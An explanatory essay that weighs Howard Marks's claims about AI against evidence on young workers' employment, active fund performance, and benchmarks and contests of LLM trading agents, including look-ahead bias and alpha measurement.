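
The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with workers in less exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, after adjusting for changes that affected whole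 firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16%. 冷眸 (2026) explains in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that, measured consistently, the gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The 19% is the relative gap in employment between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, the exposed group would have about 89. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mainly use it to assist workers.

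This is consistent with AI being a cause, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. But they call their findings descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also find no evidence of widespread job losses.

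*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for an effect of AI on employment in the Current Population Survey, the government's main survey of employment. It covers people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compares June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Summer matters because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

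Unemployment among young graduates didn't jump in summer 2026, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures leave out people who want a job but aren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

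The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result therefore counts against mass unemployment among graduates, but is little evidence of whether they got the jobs they trained for. Fairlie and Wu also list four studies, including *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, that found sizeable declines, and four that found limited effects or other explanations.

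In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. But people don't always know why they lost a job, and they can't report losing one that an employer never advertised. If the Stanford economists are right that the damage comes through hiring, the survey would miss most of it.

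Economy-wide figures don't look like mass replacement either. If companies were producing more with far fewer people, output per hour would be rising fast. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years. That pace fits the slow, 20-year version of Davis's estimate.

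Workers' share of income looks worse. In December, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The decline is relevant to Marks's question about who will receive the income, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If national income grows by 4% while workers' share falls from 50% to 49.6%, their total pay rises by 3.2%. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high profits in other industries.

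Marks was therefore closest to right about entry-level work, especially about where experienced people will come from. 冷眸 points out that beginners learn by searching, drafting and filling in spreadsheets, so a company that gives those tasks to AI also loses a way to train them. Each company has a reason to let others do the training, because a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. If they all do this, they could run short of senior analysts in ten years, even if AI never gets good enough to replace one.

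This evidence is a weak guide to the agents of late 2026. The payroll data end in June and the graduate survey in August, when the best agent could do about a sixth of the freelance projects. Employers also need time to reorganise. The figures are a good reason to doubt that AI had caused mass unemployment by the summer, but they offer little reassurance about 2028.

### The call for a task force

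On September 20, 2026, Marks called for a task force to study the effects of AI, according to 金融界's *霍华德·马克斯倾向美联储减少沟通让经济自行运行，并呼吁成立人工智能工作组* (2026). Wallstreetcn adds that he wanted it to cover employment, taxes and government revenue, and that he asked whether an AI that replaces workers can also replace taxpayers. By then he had become calmer about AI, or at least was trying to be. He said people should let go of what they can't change, and quoted his wife's description of worrying as bleeding in advance.

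Other taxes could replace some of the revenue the government loses when AI replaces a worker. An American who earns $100,000 a year brings in roughly $28,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, including the employer's share. If the employer replaces her with a cheap AI and keeps the savings as profit, it owes 21% corporate tax on them, or about $21,000. The government loses perhaps a quarter of the revenue and may also have to support the worker. If competition forces the employer to cut its prices instead, it has no extra profit to tax, but customers will spend their savings on something else, and that money becomes somebody's taxable income.

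## Marks's argument that AI can out-invest most people

Investing is office work too, and Marks wrote in the February memo that people in his profession often ask him what AI means for their jobs or firms. People usually summarize his answer as saying that AI is a better investor than most people. But an AI could be better than the typical person, an index fund, or the best human investors, and these are very different achievements.

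Marks claims that AI invests better than the typical person, but he expects a few people to stay ahead of it. He never says whether it would beat an index fund. He describes an AI trying to beat the market, but only to explain that it would look for stocks like those that did well in the past.

Marks expects AI to push out investors who lack exceptional insight, which by his account is most of them. The Chanticleer column that Hearts and Minds Investments republished concludes, more comfortingly, that investing is a field where "humans can still beat the machines", but this is true of only a few humans.

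### How good most investors are

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, regularly publishes SPIVA, a count of how many active funds do worse than the index for their part of the market. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, after 79% in 2025. The half-year should have suited these funds, because a manager could get ahead just by owning some smaller companies. Shares in medium-sized companies rose 17% and shares in small ones rose 24%, against 10% for the S&P 500.

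Ten years is a fairer test than six months. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* covers the decade to the end of 2025 for both mutual funds and the institutional accounts that managers run for large clients such as pension funds.

| Share doing worse than their index over ten years | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Stock mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| Institutional stock accounts | 72% | 80% |
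| Bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |
| Institutional bond accounts | 42% | 50% |

An AI could therefore have beaten 80% of stock mutual funds over those ten years and still done worse than the index. Someone following a chatbot that only recommended index funds would have done better than most professional fund managers. So Marks's claim that AI can out-invest most people is probably true, but much weaker than it sounds.

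S&P earns licence fees from index funds, so it has an interest in these results. It also compares active funds with indexes, which have no running costs. Morningstar (2026) uses real index funds for the comparison and also finds that most active funds do worse. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026) uses Morningstar's figures to report that only 5% of active funds in large, fast-growing American companies survived the past ten years and beat their passive benchmark, compared with 25.5% of funds in large "value" stocks, the style closest to Marks's own. Active funds did better in the latest year, with just over 40% of all active funds surviving and beating their benchmark in the 12 months to June (Funds Society, 2026).

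Active managers have a better chance of beating the index in credit, Marks's own field. Most bond mutual funds beat their index before fees, and in the first half of 2026 only 49% of high-yield bond funds trailed theirs after fees. In distressed debt, Oaktree's speciality, a client can't simply buy an index fund instead, so an AI would have to prove itself against other managers.

### The case for AI

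Marks argues that AI can take in far more data than a person, forgets less, and is better at spotting the patterns that came before past successes. It also shouldn't feel fear or greed. He hopes it will be less prone to optimism, clinging to old beliefs and overrating the latest news, unless it has picked up these habits from its training material.

Marks takes his next premise from his son Andrew. In "Something of Value", the 2021 memo that grew out of their conversations, Andrew observed that "readily available, quantitative information about the present" can't be the key to superior investment results, because everyone has it. Marks now adds that AI can probably process this information better than anyone.

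If so, superior investors must be doing something else. They may be better at judging what the information implies, assessing managers and new products, or foreseeing a company's future. Few people are exceptional at any of these. Marks concludes that AI will push out investors who can't do them as well as it can, just as index funds pushed out active managers who didn't earn their fees.

But Andrew's premise also counts against AI. If a profit figure gives nobody an edge because everyone has it, it still gives nobody an edge when everyone has an AI that reads it perfectly. AI's speed and memory explain why a person can no longer expect to get rich by reading accounts carefully, but not how an investor would get rich by having AI read them. They would help an investor whose competitors didn't have AI.

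AI also makes more information "readily available". In 龙's transcript of the July interview, the host Sam Parr brings up Buffett reading Moody's manuals page by page and studying 800 companies. The facts in the manuals were public, but they were still valuable because few people had the patience to dig them out. A model can do the same reading very quickly. The first investors to use one this way may find some bargains, but once many others do it, that kind of patience will no longer give investors an advantage.

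Marks's conclusion that AI will push people out depends on it being better than most of them at judging people, products and the future, which is the work he thinks still pays. But the strengths he lists for AI are mostly in handling data and staying calm, and his main support for thinking it can also make these judgments better is his general belief that it can reason. He may still be right, because most people aren't very good at making them.

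Even a small improvement in judgement could be worth a lot. In the November memo, Marks considers an investor who has to be right about the economy, the industry, the company and the market. With a 60% chance on each, and assuming the four are independent, the investor gets everything right 13% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 70%, that would become 24%. The investor would still get something wrong three times out of four, but would have a big advantage over competitors at 60%. That advantage would disappear if the competitors all used the same AI.

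The comparison with index funds is also imperfect. An index fund is sure to earn roughly the market's return, so clients can see exactly what an active manager has to beat. That is why Marks said in July that indexing had exposed people who couldn't do what they claimed. An AI that picks stocks isn't sure to match the market, and a few good years could be luck.

AI could still push managers out by charging less. Suppose a manager and an AI both match the market before costs, but the manager charges 0.8% a year and the AI charges 0.1%. After 20 years, the AI's client has about 15% more money than the manager's, although the AI has shown no skill. But an index fund with the same low fee would have done just as well.

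### Fear and having nothing to lose

Marks counts AI's lack of fear as a strength. In the next paragraph, he lists as weaknesses that AI has no "skin in the game", meaning no money of its own at risk, and doesn't feel the fear of losing capital. Both can be true because fear can hurt and help investors. It makes them sell in a panic after prices have fallen, but it also stops them from betting so much that one mistake ruins them.

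Software can have restraint without any feelings. For example, if a bet wins 60% of the time and either doubles the stake or loses it, someone who cares only about the average result should stake everything every time. After ten bets, the average outcome is about 6.2 times the starting money, but the chance of having any money left is only 0.6%. Someone who stakes a fifth of their money each time can't be wiped out, and their money grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. A fund's owner can write that limit into the software, so the restraint that Marks fears AI may lack is probably one of the easier things to give it.

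Skin in the game is also a less reliable safeguard than Marks suggests. Many hedge fund managers take a share of profits but don't pay back a share of losses, which gives them a reason to gamble with clients' money. An AI doesn't earn a bonus, but if the person who sets its instructions does, the AI may end up gambling on that person's behalf. The owner can also still panic and switch the AI off if its portfolio falls by 40%.

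Marks is more convincing when he writes that the best investors sense risk intuitively. Limiting the size of a bet reduces the damage from an unforeseen danger, but it doesn't help anyone notice the danger. But unease only helps an investor who feels it at a different time from everyone else. Oaktree was worried in 2007, when other lenders were relaxed, and it bought in late 2008, when they were terrified. Fear was an obstacle that autumn, and Marks said in July that he had seen the same awful news as everyone else and had somehow got past it.

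### Buying after Lehman

Oaktree's purchases after Lehman failed are the best example of what Marks thinks AI can't do. With no precedent to go on, Karsh invested about $7 billion, over 60% of Oaktree's distressed-debt fund, in 15 weeks. The reasoning was that buying would be right if the financial system survived and would make no difference if it collapsed.

An AI could easily produce that argument. It doesn't require any data on how often financial systems collapse, and it resembles Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God. Marks's argument also leaves out the possibility of a long depression like the one in the 1930s. Oaktree would still have had clients who wanted their money back, and many of the companies whose debt it had bought would have been unable to pay, so the decision to buy would have mattered a great deal.

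The decision therefore depended on price. Suppose a company's debt sells for 50 cents on the dollar, and its lenders will eventually recover 80 cents after an ordinary recession but only 30 after a depression. A buyer gains 30 cents or loses 20, so buying is profitable on average if the chance of a depression is below 60%. At a price of 70 cents, the buyer gains 10 or loses 40, so that chance must be below 20%.

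An AI would probably estimate the recoveries well, because there is a long record of defaults. The chance of a depression is much harder to estimate, but a buyer at 50 cents doesn't need to know it precisely. Oaktree needed good judgement to act at all, but low prices gave it a lot of room for error.

Nobody knows what an AI would have done. A model trained on data from the decades before 2008 might have bought because very cheap debt usually recovered, or waited because prices were still falling. Asking a current model doesn't settle this, because its training data includes how the crisis ended. Tests of AI investors have to get around the same problem. AI's results in mathematics show that it can produce something new, but a computer can check a proof immediately, whereas Oaktree had to wait to find out whether it was right.

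Oaktree had cash as well as judgement. It had raised the $11 billion before the crisis, and investors in funds of this kind generally can't take their money back when prices fall. Others may have seen the same bargains but been unable to buy them. An AI adviser could have recommended buying every week, but it would have needed clients who trusted it with billions of dollars while the news got worse.

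### Judging people

Marks credits part of Oaktree's success to choosing the right counterparties, the people and firms on the other side of its deals. In the July interview he talked about meeting someone and feeling, for no reason he could name, that something was wrong. A friend had described this to him as the hairs on the back of your neck standing up, a physical reaction that AI can't have. Later in 2026, on the podcast People by WTF, he doubted that AI could talk to five chief executives and work out which one was Steve Jobs, or pick the next Amazon from five business plans, according to Krasnova's report for the financial site Oninvest.

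Most people couldn't do that either. Marks's own standard is whether some human can do better than AI, so the difficulty for AI does little to support his case. Intuition about crooks is also hard to check, because a lender who walks away from a deal often never learns whether the borrower was honest. Oaktree could look up what later happened to the people it turned down and compare them with those it accepted. Without that comparison, it is easy to remember the warnings that came true and forget the honest people who also seemed a bit off.

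Trust is a better reason to expect people to keep an advantage. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Oaktree was the largest creditor of Osprey, an entity Enron had kept off its balance sheet, and Buffett was the second largest. According to 龙, Buffett gave Oaktree his voting rights, and Karsh led a restructuring that was very profitable. An AI might have designed an equally good plan, but Buffett probably wouldn't have given his votes to something he couldn't hold responsible.

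Marks also thinks superior investors will add value by checking AI's ideas before anyone acts on them. On yes-or-no calls, a person who overrules an AI improves its results only if the AI was wrong on more than half of the calls reversed. For example, if an AI is right on 60 of 100 calls and a person reverses 20, including 12 that were right, the total falls to 56. Marks believes that few people can pick out the calls an AI is likely to get wrong, which implies that most people who overrule an AI will make its results worse.

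It is also hard to know who the superior investors are. Among thousands of investors, some will beat any AI over any given period by luck, so Marks's prediction that some humans will stay ahead is almost bound to look true. But clients need to identify those people in advance. ETF Trends (2026) reports that, of the American stock funds in the top quarter in 2021, only 0.46% stayed there through 2025. If performance were pure chance, each fund would have a one-in-four chance of staying in the top quarter each year, and about 0.39% would stay for all four years after 2021. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* similarly found that fewer funds stayed in the top half for five years than chance would predict.

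These figures show why a client would struggle to tell a skilled manager from a lucky one, though they don't rule out skill. Even a manager good enough to have a 40% chance of reaching the top quarter each year would do it four more times in a row only 2.6% of the time.

### Where the winnings come from

If AI turns out to be good at choosing investments, other investors have to lose what it wins. "The Arithmetic of Active Management", a 1991 article by the economist William Sharpe, explains why. If the market returns 10% in a year, index investors earn 10% before costs because they hold every stock in proportion to its size. Active investors together own the rest of the market, which is the same mix of stocks, so as a group they also earn 10% before costs.

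If a quarter of the active money beats the market's 10% return by 2 points, the other three quarters must earn 9.33% on average, about 0.67 points less than the market, for active money as a whole to earn 10%. If active investing costs 0.8% a year and an index fund costs 0.1%, the winners keep 11.2%, the index investors 9.9% and the losers about 8.5%.

The arithmetic is slightly idealised, because index funds have to trade when companies join or leave an index, and active investors can make a little money from those trades. The arithmetic also applies to the amount of money invested rather than the number of funds, so if a few large investors win, a large majority of funds can lose even before fees. The winners may not be mutual funds.

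AI's advantage must therefore shrink as more people use it. If a quarter of active money follows a good AI, it can gain 2 points while everyone else loses only 0.67. For the AI's followers to gain the same 2 points, everyone else would have to lose 2 points if half the money followed it, 6 if three quarters did, and 18 if nine tenths did. Investors wouldn't accept 18-point losses for long. If everyone followed the AI, there would be no other investors to gain from.

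This is also a problem for the superior humans whom Marks expects to survive, because they profit from other people's mistakes and he expects AI to push out the people who make the most mistakes. In the earlier example, the skilled quarter of active money gains 2 points and the rest loses 0.67. If two thirds of the rest moved into index funds, the two sides would be the same size, and the investors left on the losing side would have to lose 2 points for the skilled ones to keep gaining 2. The skilled investors could still be better than AI and earn less than they do now.

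Marks took a similar view of AI itself on People by WTF. In Krasnova's account, he said that AI can make analysis more disciplined, but that the models have similar intelligence and knowledge, so in theory they will all recommend the same strategy. People use AI to get rich, but they can't all get rich from average results.

In practice the results won't be identical, because investors will give their models different instructions, private data and risk limits. A firm with a better model could also stay ahead for a while. But similar models may make similar mistakes. If they all underestimate the same risk in one kind of loan, lenders will compete to make those loans, and many will get into trouble at the same time. An investor who had stayed out and kept some cash could then buy the debt cheaply, much as Oaktree did in 2008.

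Asking Claude only for ideas that go against the consensus isn't a solution, because most of those ideas will probably be wrong. Marks pointed out that other investors are clever, educated and highly motivated, so their consensus is usually about as close to the right answer as anyone can get. To beat the market, an investor has to disagree with the consensus and be right. Marks calls this ability "second-level thinking", and said in July that he can teach people why it matters but not how to have the insight. He didn't know whether AI could have it.

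## What tests of AI investors have found

There are three ways to test an AI investor. A backtest replays past prices and news, has the AI trade as if they were current, and calculates what it would have earned. In paper trading, the AI trades in today's market with pretend money. In a real-money test, it trades with actual money and can lose it.

A backtest can cover decades, and anyone can repeat it with another model, but the model's training data may include how those years turned out. A live test, with pretend or real money, avoids this problem because the results don't exist yet. But it takes a year to produce a year of results, and it can't be repeated live over the same days with a later model. Tests with pretend money also tend to overstate the returns of an AI that trades a lot, because a simulated order usually goes through at the price on the screen, while a large real purchase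 pushes the price up. Tests with real money include the actual trading costs, but few people will leave much money with an unproven AI for long.

### Look-ahead bias

An AI model tested on past years can look like a good forecaster just by remembering what happened, a flaw called look-ahead bias. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2025 to pick stocks for 2021. It buys Nvidia, whose shares more than doubled that year, and avoids Zoom, whose shares lost almost half their value. It may give sensible reasons, such as demand for chips and the end of lockdowns, but its training text also includes a great deal written after 2021 about how both companies did.

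Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much stock history a model had memorized. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

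Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. The benchmark StockBench avoids the problem by using only the months after the models' training data ends, and LiveTradeBench avoids it by trading live for 50 days, but both samples are short. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead hid stock names and dates, which let them use more than two years of data. To check that the stocks were hard to recognize, they asked ten models to identify them. Even the best model included the right stock among its five guesses only about 10% of the time.

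Future information can also leak into a backtest by accident. Suppose a company reports good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, and its shares jump the next morning. If the researcher matches news to prices by date alone, the AI reads the report and buys at the 16:00 price, which was set before the report came out. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data, buying a stock after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it used headlines only after publication and had to trade the next morning.

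Hindsight can affect the list of stocks too. Wang's models chose from 56 companies that are large today, a list that leaves out companies that have since shrunk or failed. As a result, an equal investment in each of the 56 returned 40% in 2020, against 17% for an S&P 500 fund, and even random picks from the list would probably have beaten the index.

### Why a few months say little about skill

In Wang's backtests, a typical one-year result had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, even after adjusting for market movements. In an ordinary year, chance raises or lowers the result by roughly that much.

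If an AI has enough skill to beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, its expected lead after three months is half a point, while luck typically adds or subtracts 3.6 points. It would therefore be behind the market after three months about 44% of the time, compared with 50% for an AI with no skill. A longer test helps, but slowly, because the expected lead grows in proportion to time while the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of time. After ten years, the skilled AI would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of being behind. Its expected lead would take about 52 years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

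Contests make this worse because people hear mostly about the winner. If eight models with no skill each have an even chance of making money, at least one will make money 99.6% of the time. The same model can also do well or badly by chance, because language models vary their answers. When Wang ran a model twice on the same period, changing only the random seed, the two returns differed by 5.2 points on average.

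Researchers can get more data from a short period by running many models many times and scoring each trade separately, but all the results still come from the same market history.

### The newest tests against the market

Beating an index doesn't by itself show skill at choosing stocks. Suppose an AI buys only technology companies in a year when they rise 20% and the whole market rises 10%. It beats the index by 10 points, but so does a cheap fund that owns every technology company. Researchers therefore measure alpha, the return left after subtracting what an investor could have earned by holding the market and the same styles of stock.

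Wang tested six models on 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Each managed $100,000 on paper, could trade after every fifth trading day, and paid realistic costs. The returns below are averages for each model when it couldn't see the companies' names.

| Return | 2020 | 2022 | 2026, to 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Best model | +25.4% | +1.4% | +8.1% |
| Worst model | +0.9% | −8.4% | −0.6% |
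| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

In 2022, the models' runs lost about 4% on average, while the 56 companies' stocks fell 12.4% on average. The models lost less mostly because they kept more than half their money in cash. An investor who put 44% in the 56 stocks, the models' average share, and left the rest in cash would have lost about 5%, so the models' choice of stocks made little difference.

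The trend-following rule buys stocks whose recent average price has risen above a longer-term average, without making any forecast. It beat every model in 2020 and 2026, though it benefited from a list of companies chosen with hindsight. In 2022, five of the six models beat it.

Wang had 91 results, including those from runs in which models could see the names, and none had an alpha clearly different from zero. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced each stock a model had traded with a random one from the same sector. The models' own choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from guessing.

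Removing the headlines hardly changed returns for the two models Wang tested this way. Giving the models another company's headlines lowered returns by 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits poorly with Marks's argument that AI can process readily available information better than anyone. AI may be able to do that, but the price had usually moved by the time these models could trade.

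Wang used small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on work closer to a fund researcher's. Each model wrote a program to choose Chinese stocks, tried up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and committed to one. Qian and colleagues then ran that program on data from 2024. They repeated this at every level of reasoning effort each model offers, which produced 38 programs.

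Thirteen of the 38 programs made money. Only one, by GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, beat the average stock, returning 18.4% against 17.1%, and one narrow win in 38 attempts is no evidence of skill. The comparison is a bit unfair to the programs, because most had under half their money in stocks and their cash earned no interest. But a program with 41% of its money in stocks would have made about 7% before costs if those stocks had matched the average, and 25 of the programs made nothing or lost money.

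Qian and colleagues found that the models had some ability to rank stocks, but the programs bought only the 75 they ranked highest. For six of the nine models, those 75 did worse than the stocks ranked just below them. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model overall, did best by staying out of the market: its highest-scoring program held cash on 75% of days and first bought stocks on 28 February, after the market had fallen about 30% and begun to recover. The program ended the year up 10.7%.

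The models' training data probably covered 2024, so look-ahead bias, if it had any effect, should have helped them. More thinking didn't reliably raise scores, since six of the nine models did best below their maximum effort. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but nothing in these results suggests that investing skill improves at the same rate as skill at mathematics or programming.

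Zhu and colleagues reported the most flattering returns. They had ten models trade large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, using only prices and trading volumes. The index gained 37%. Five models beat it, as many as chance would predict, and the best, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85%. But almost all the models' gains came from the market and from styles of stock that did well in those years. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, the return left after accounting for those two sources, and it was 0.2% over the whole period. The worst alpha was −78%. An ordinary machine-learning program, which learns from past prices and can't read text, gained 87%. Its worst fall during the period was 7%, compared with 24% for Qwen.

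The three tests give little reason to think that these models could beat an index by choosing stocks. They don't refute Marks's weaker claim, because most professional managers also trail the index.

Earlier research had seemed much more promising, but Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that its tests were small. FinMem, an AI trading system, was tested on five stocks over six months, and another system, TradingAgents, on three stocks over three months. Many studies chose famous stocks that had done well, such as Tesla and Amazon.

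Li and colleagues first repeated FinMem's test on the same stocks and dates. FinMem's creators had reported a 62% gain on Tesla, but in the repeat it gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another. Both results still beat holding Tesla's shares, which fell 20%. On Microsoft, FinMem's creators had reported a 23% gain. In the repeat, FinMem lost 7% with the first model and gained 13% with the second, while holding the shares gained 21%.

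Li and colleagues then extended the test to two decades and more than 100 stocks, including those of companies that had since disappeared from the market. Most of the AI systems' advantage vanished, even though their models' training data covered most of those 20 years. The systems were too cautious when prices rose and too aggressive when they fell. The models they used are now old, but a short test can still overstate an AI system's advantage.

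### Contests and real money

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In a round on US technology stocks, eight models traded in four two-week competitions with $10,000 each time (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20, which had the best result, made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

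The first season, in which the models traded cryptocurrencies, ended on 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max turned its $10,000 into $12,231 and DeepSeek finished with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799 left, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. The six models together lost 30% of their money in just over two weeks.

These losses are too large and too common to be entirely bad luck, but the 32 results aren't independent. The models traded similar stocks over the same few weeks, so one bad week could hurt most of them. One of the competitions also called for heavy borrowing. Jay Azhang, who founded Nof1, told Bloomberg that models mistime trades, get the size of their bets wrong and trade too often, and that they need sophisticated software around them to have a chance. Nof1 is building a system for people who want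 AI trading agents, so he has a reason to say this, but the trading records seem to support his claims.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in each, but that would happen by luck anyway. The typical model made money in only two of the 11, a more informative result that ThinkAdvisor also reported.

A contest in Hong Kong had less extreme results. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that each started with $100,000 and traded live for six weeks from April, mainly in currencies. Qwen gained 9.9%, while DeepSeek, which had come second in the earlier contest, came last with a loss of 15.1%. (The school names Qwen as the winner but also credits Kimi with the strongest return.) Qwen had also won the earlier contest, but the winner of that contest had about a one-in-ten chance of winning this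 one by luck.

In a contest that the company Rallies AI began in November 2025, ChatGPT turned $100,000 into about $172,400 while the S&P 500 rose 11.3%, according to Value the Markets' *AI Models Compete in Stock Picking Contest with Surprising Outcomes*. Luck could well explain this result, because several models competed and there have been many such contests. An AI that puts its money into a few volatile stocks will sometimes make gains this large.

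*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers far more agents. In February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days in 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies that mostly began as jokes. They showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. From June to August, a second group traded other contracts, mostly with pretend money. That group lost money and did worse than a benchmark based on ordinary retail traders.

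That last result counts against even the claim that AI beats most people. But memecoins and short-term bets are close to gambling, and few people who trade them do well. Marks was writing about investors who work out what a company is worth and hold its shares or debt for years, and a contest that lasts a few weeks can't test that kind of investing.

### AI against people

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. Elm, an investment firm, has a game in which players see the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out. They bet on whether the S&P 500 and US government bonds will rise or fall. The game covers 15 days between 2008 and 2022. Four models played it ten times each, starting with an imaginary $1 million.

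| Model | Direction right | Sessions in which it beat people | Average bet on stocks | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 61% | 76% | 10.8 times its money | $2.59 million |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 63% | 6.9 times | $1.47 million |
| Grok | 49% | 51% | 11.9 times | $0.97 million |
| Gemini | 42% | 43% | 11.7 times | $0.49 million |

Five very successful professional traders had played an earlier version. They predicted the direction of the markets about as well as Claude and ChatGPT, and ended with $2.3 million on average. A stronger Claude model, Opus 4.7, predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time and ended with $3.3 million.

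This is the best evidence for Marks's claim about most people, and it even suggests that AI can match some of the best. But 15 days with two bets each make only 30 bets, and playing the game ten times doesn't add new days. A player who guesses will get between 32% and 68% of 30 bets right about 95% of the time, so even the stronger Claude's score could barely be luck. The models had probably also read about those days in training. Elm Wealth told them to reason without market data and monitored the reasoning of all but Grok, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The game also gives players the next day's newspaper, which real investors don't have. It tests whether a player understands how markets react to news, which is only part of investing.

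The most striking claim that AI beats professionals comes from the Stanford accounting professor Ed deHaan and three colleagues. They built an "AI analyst" and had it adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 American stock funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020, using only public information. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) reports that the managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter, that the AI's changes added another $17.1 million, and that the AI did better than 93% of the managers.

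If this holds up, an AI could have beaten both the index and most professionals. It would also fit Marks's prediction that a few people will stay ahead. The researchers spent a year looking for a mistake and didn't find one. But CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the AI analyst is a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. Unlike a language model, it can't read Marks's memos or discuss a company's managers. It looked for statistical links between 170 variables and later returns, and relied mostly on simple variables such as a company's size and how much its shares trade.

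The researchers retrained the program each year on the data available by then, so its training data, unlike a language model's, included nothing from the years that followed. But they chose the method and variables with hindsight. A fund manager in 1990 had neither this method nor the computing power to use it on this scale. The AI analyst was also the only investor of its kind in the simulation. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, said much of its advantage would disappear if every investor used it. So the study is good evidence that managers missed profits hidden in public data, but not that an AI could earn them today.

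In a Harvard study described in Entrepreneur's *New Harvard Study Shows AI Could Replace Most Mutual Fund Managers*, an AI predicted the direction of 71% of fund managers' trades between 1990 and 2023. A client might reasonably ask why a manager whose trades a program can predict charges so much. But the result doesn't show whether an AI would invest better, because a fund that copies a manager who trails the index will also trail the index.

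### Is AI free of human bias?

Marks hoped that AI would be less emotional and less biased than people, unless it had learned their habits from its training material. It seems to have learned several of those habits.

The stock market crash of 2020 is the nearest thing to a test of Marks's example of buying after Lehman. At the market's peak on 19 February, Wang's models had 69% of their money in stocks on average. At the bottom on 23 March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42%. Frightened people also sell in a crash and are slow to buy back, while Oaktree did the opposite in 2008. The models need not have felt fear. Each weekly summary gave them a label for the state of the market, such as "risk-off", and they may have done what most writing about risk recommends.

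The models also overrated recent good news, which Marks hoped AI would avoid. All five that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock if its recent headlines were positive. They bought 7.9% of the available stocks with good news about earnings or forecasts, compared with 1.6% of those with no good news. But Wang found almost no relation between a stock's news score and its return over the following week.

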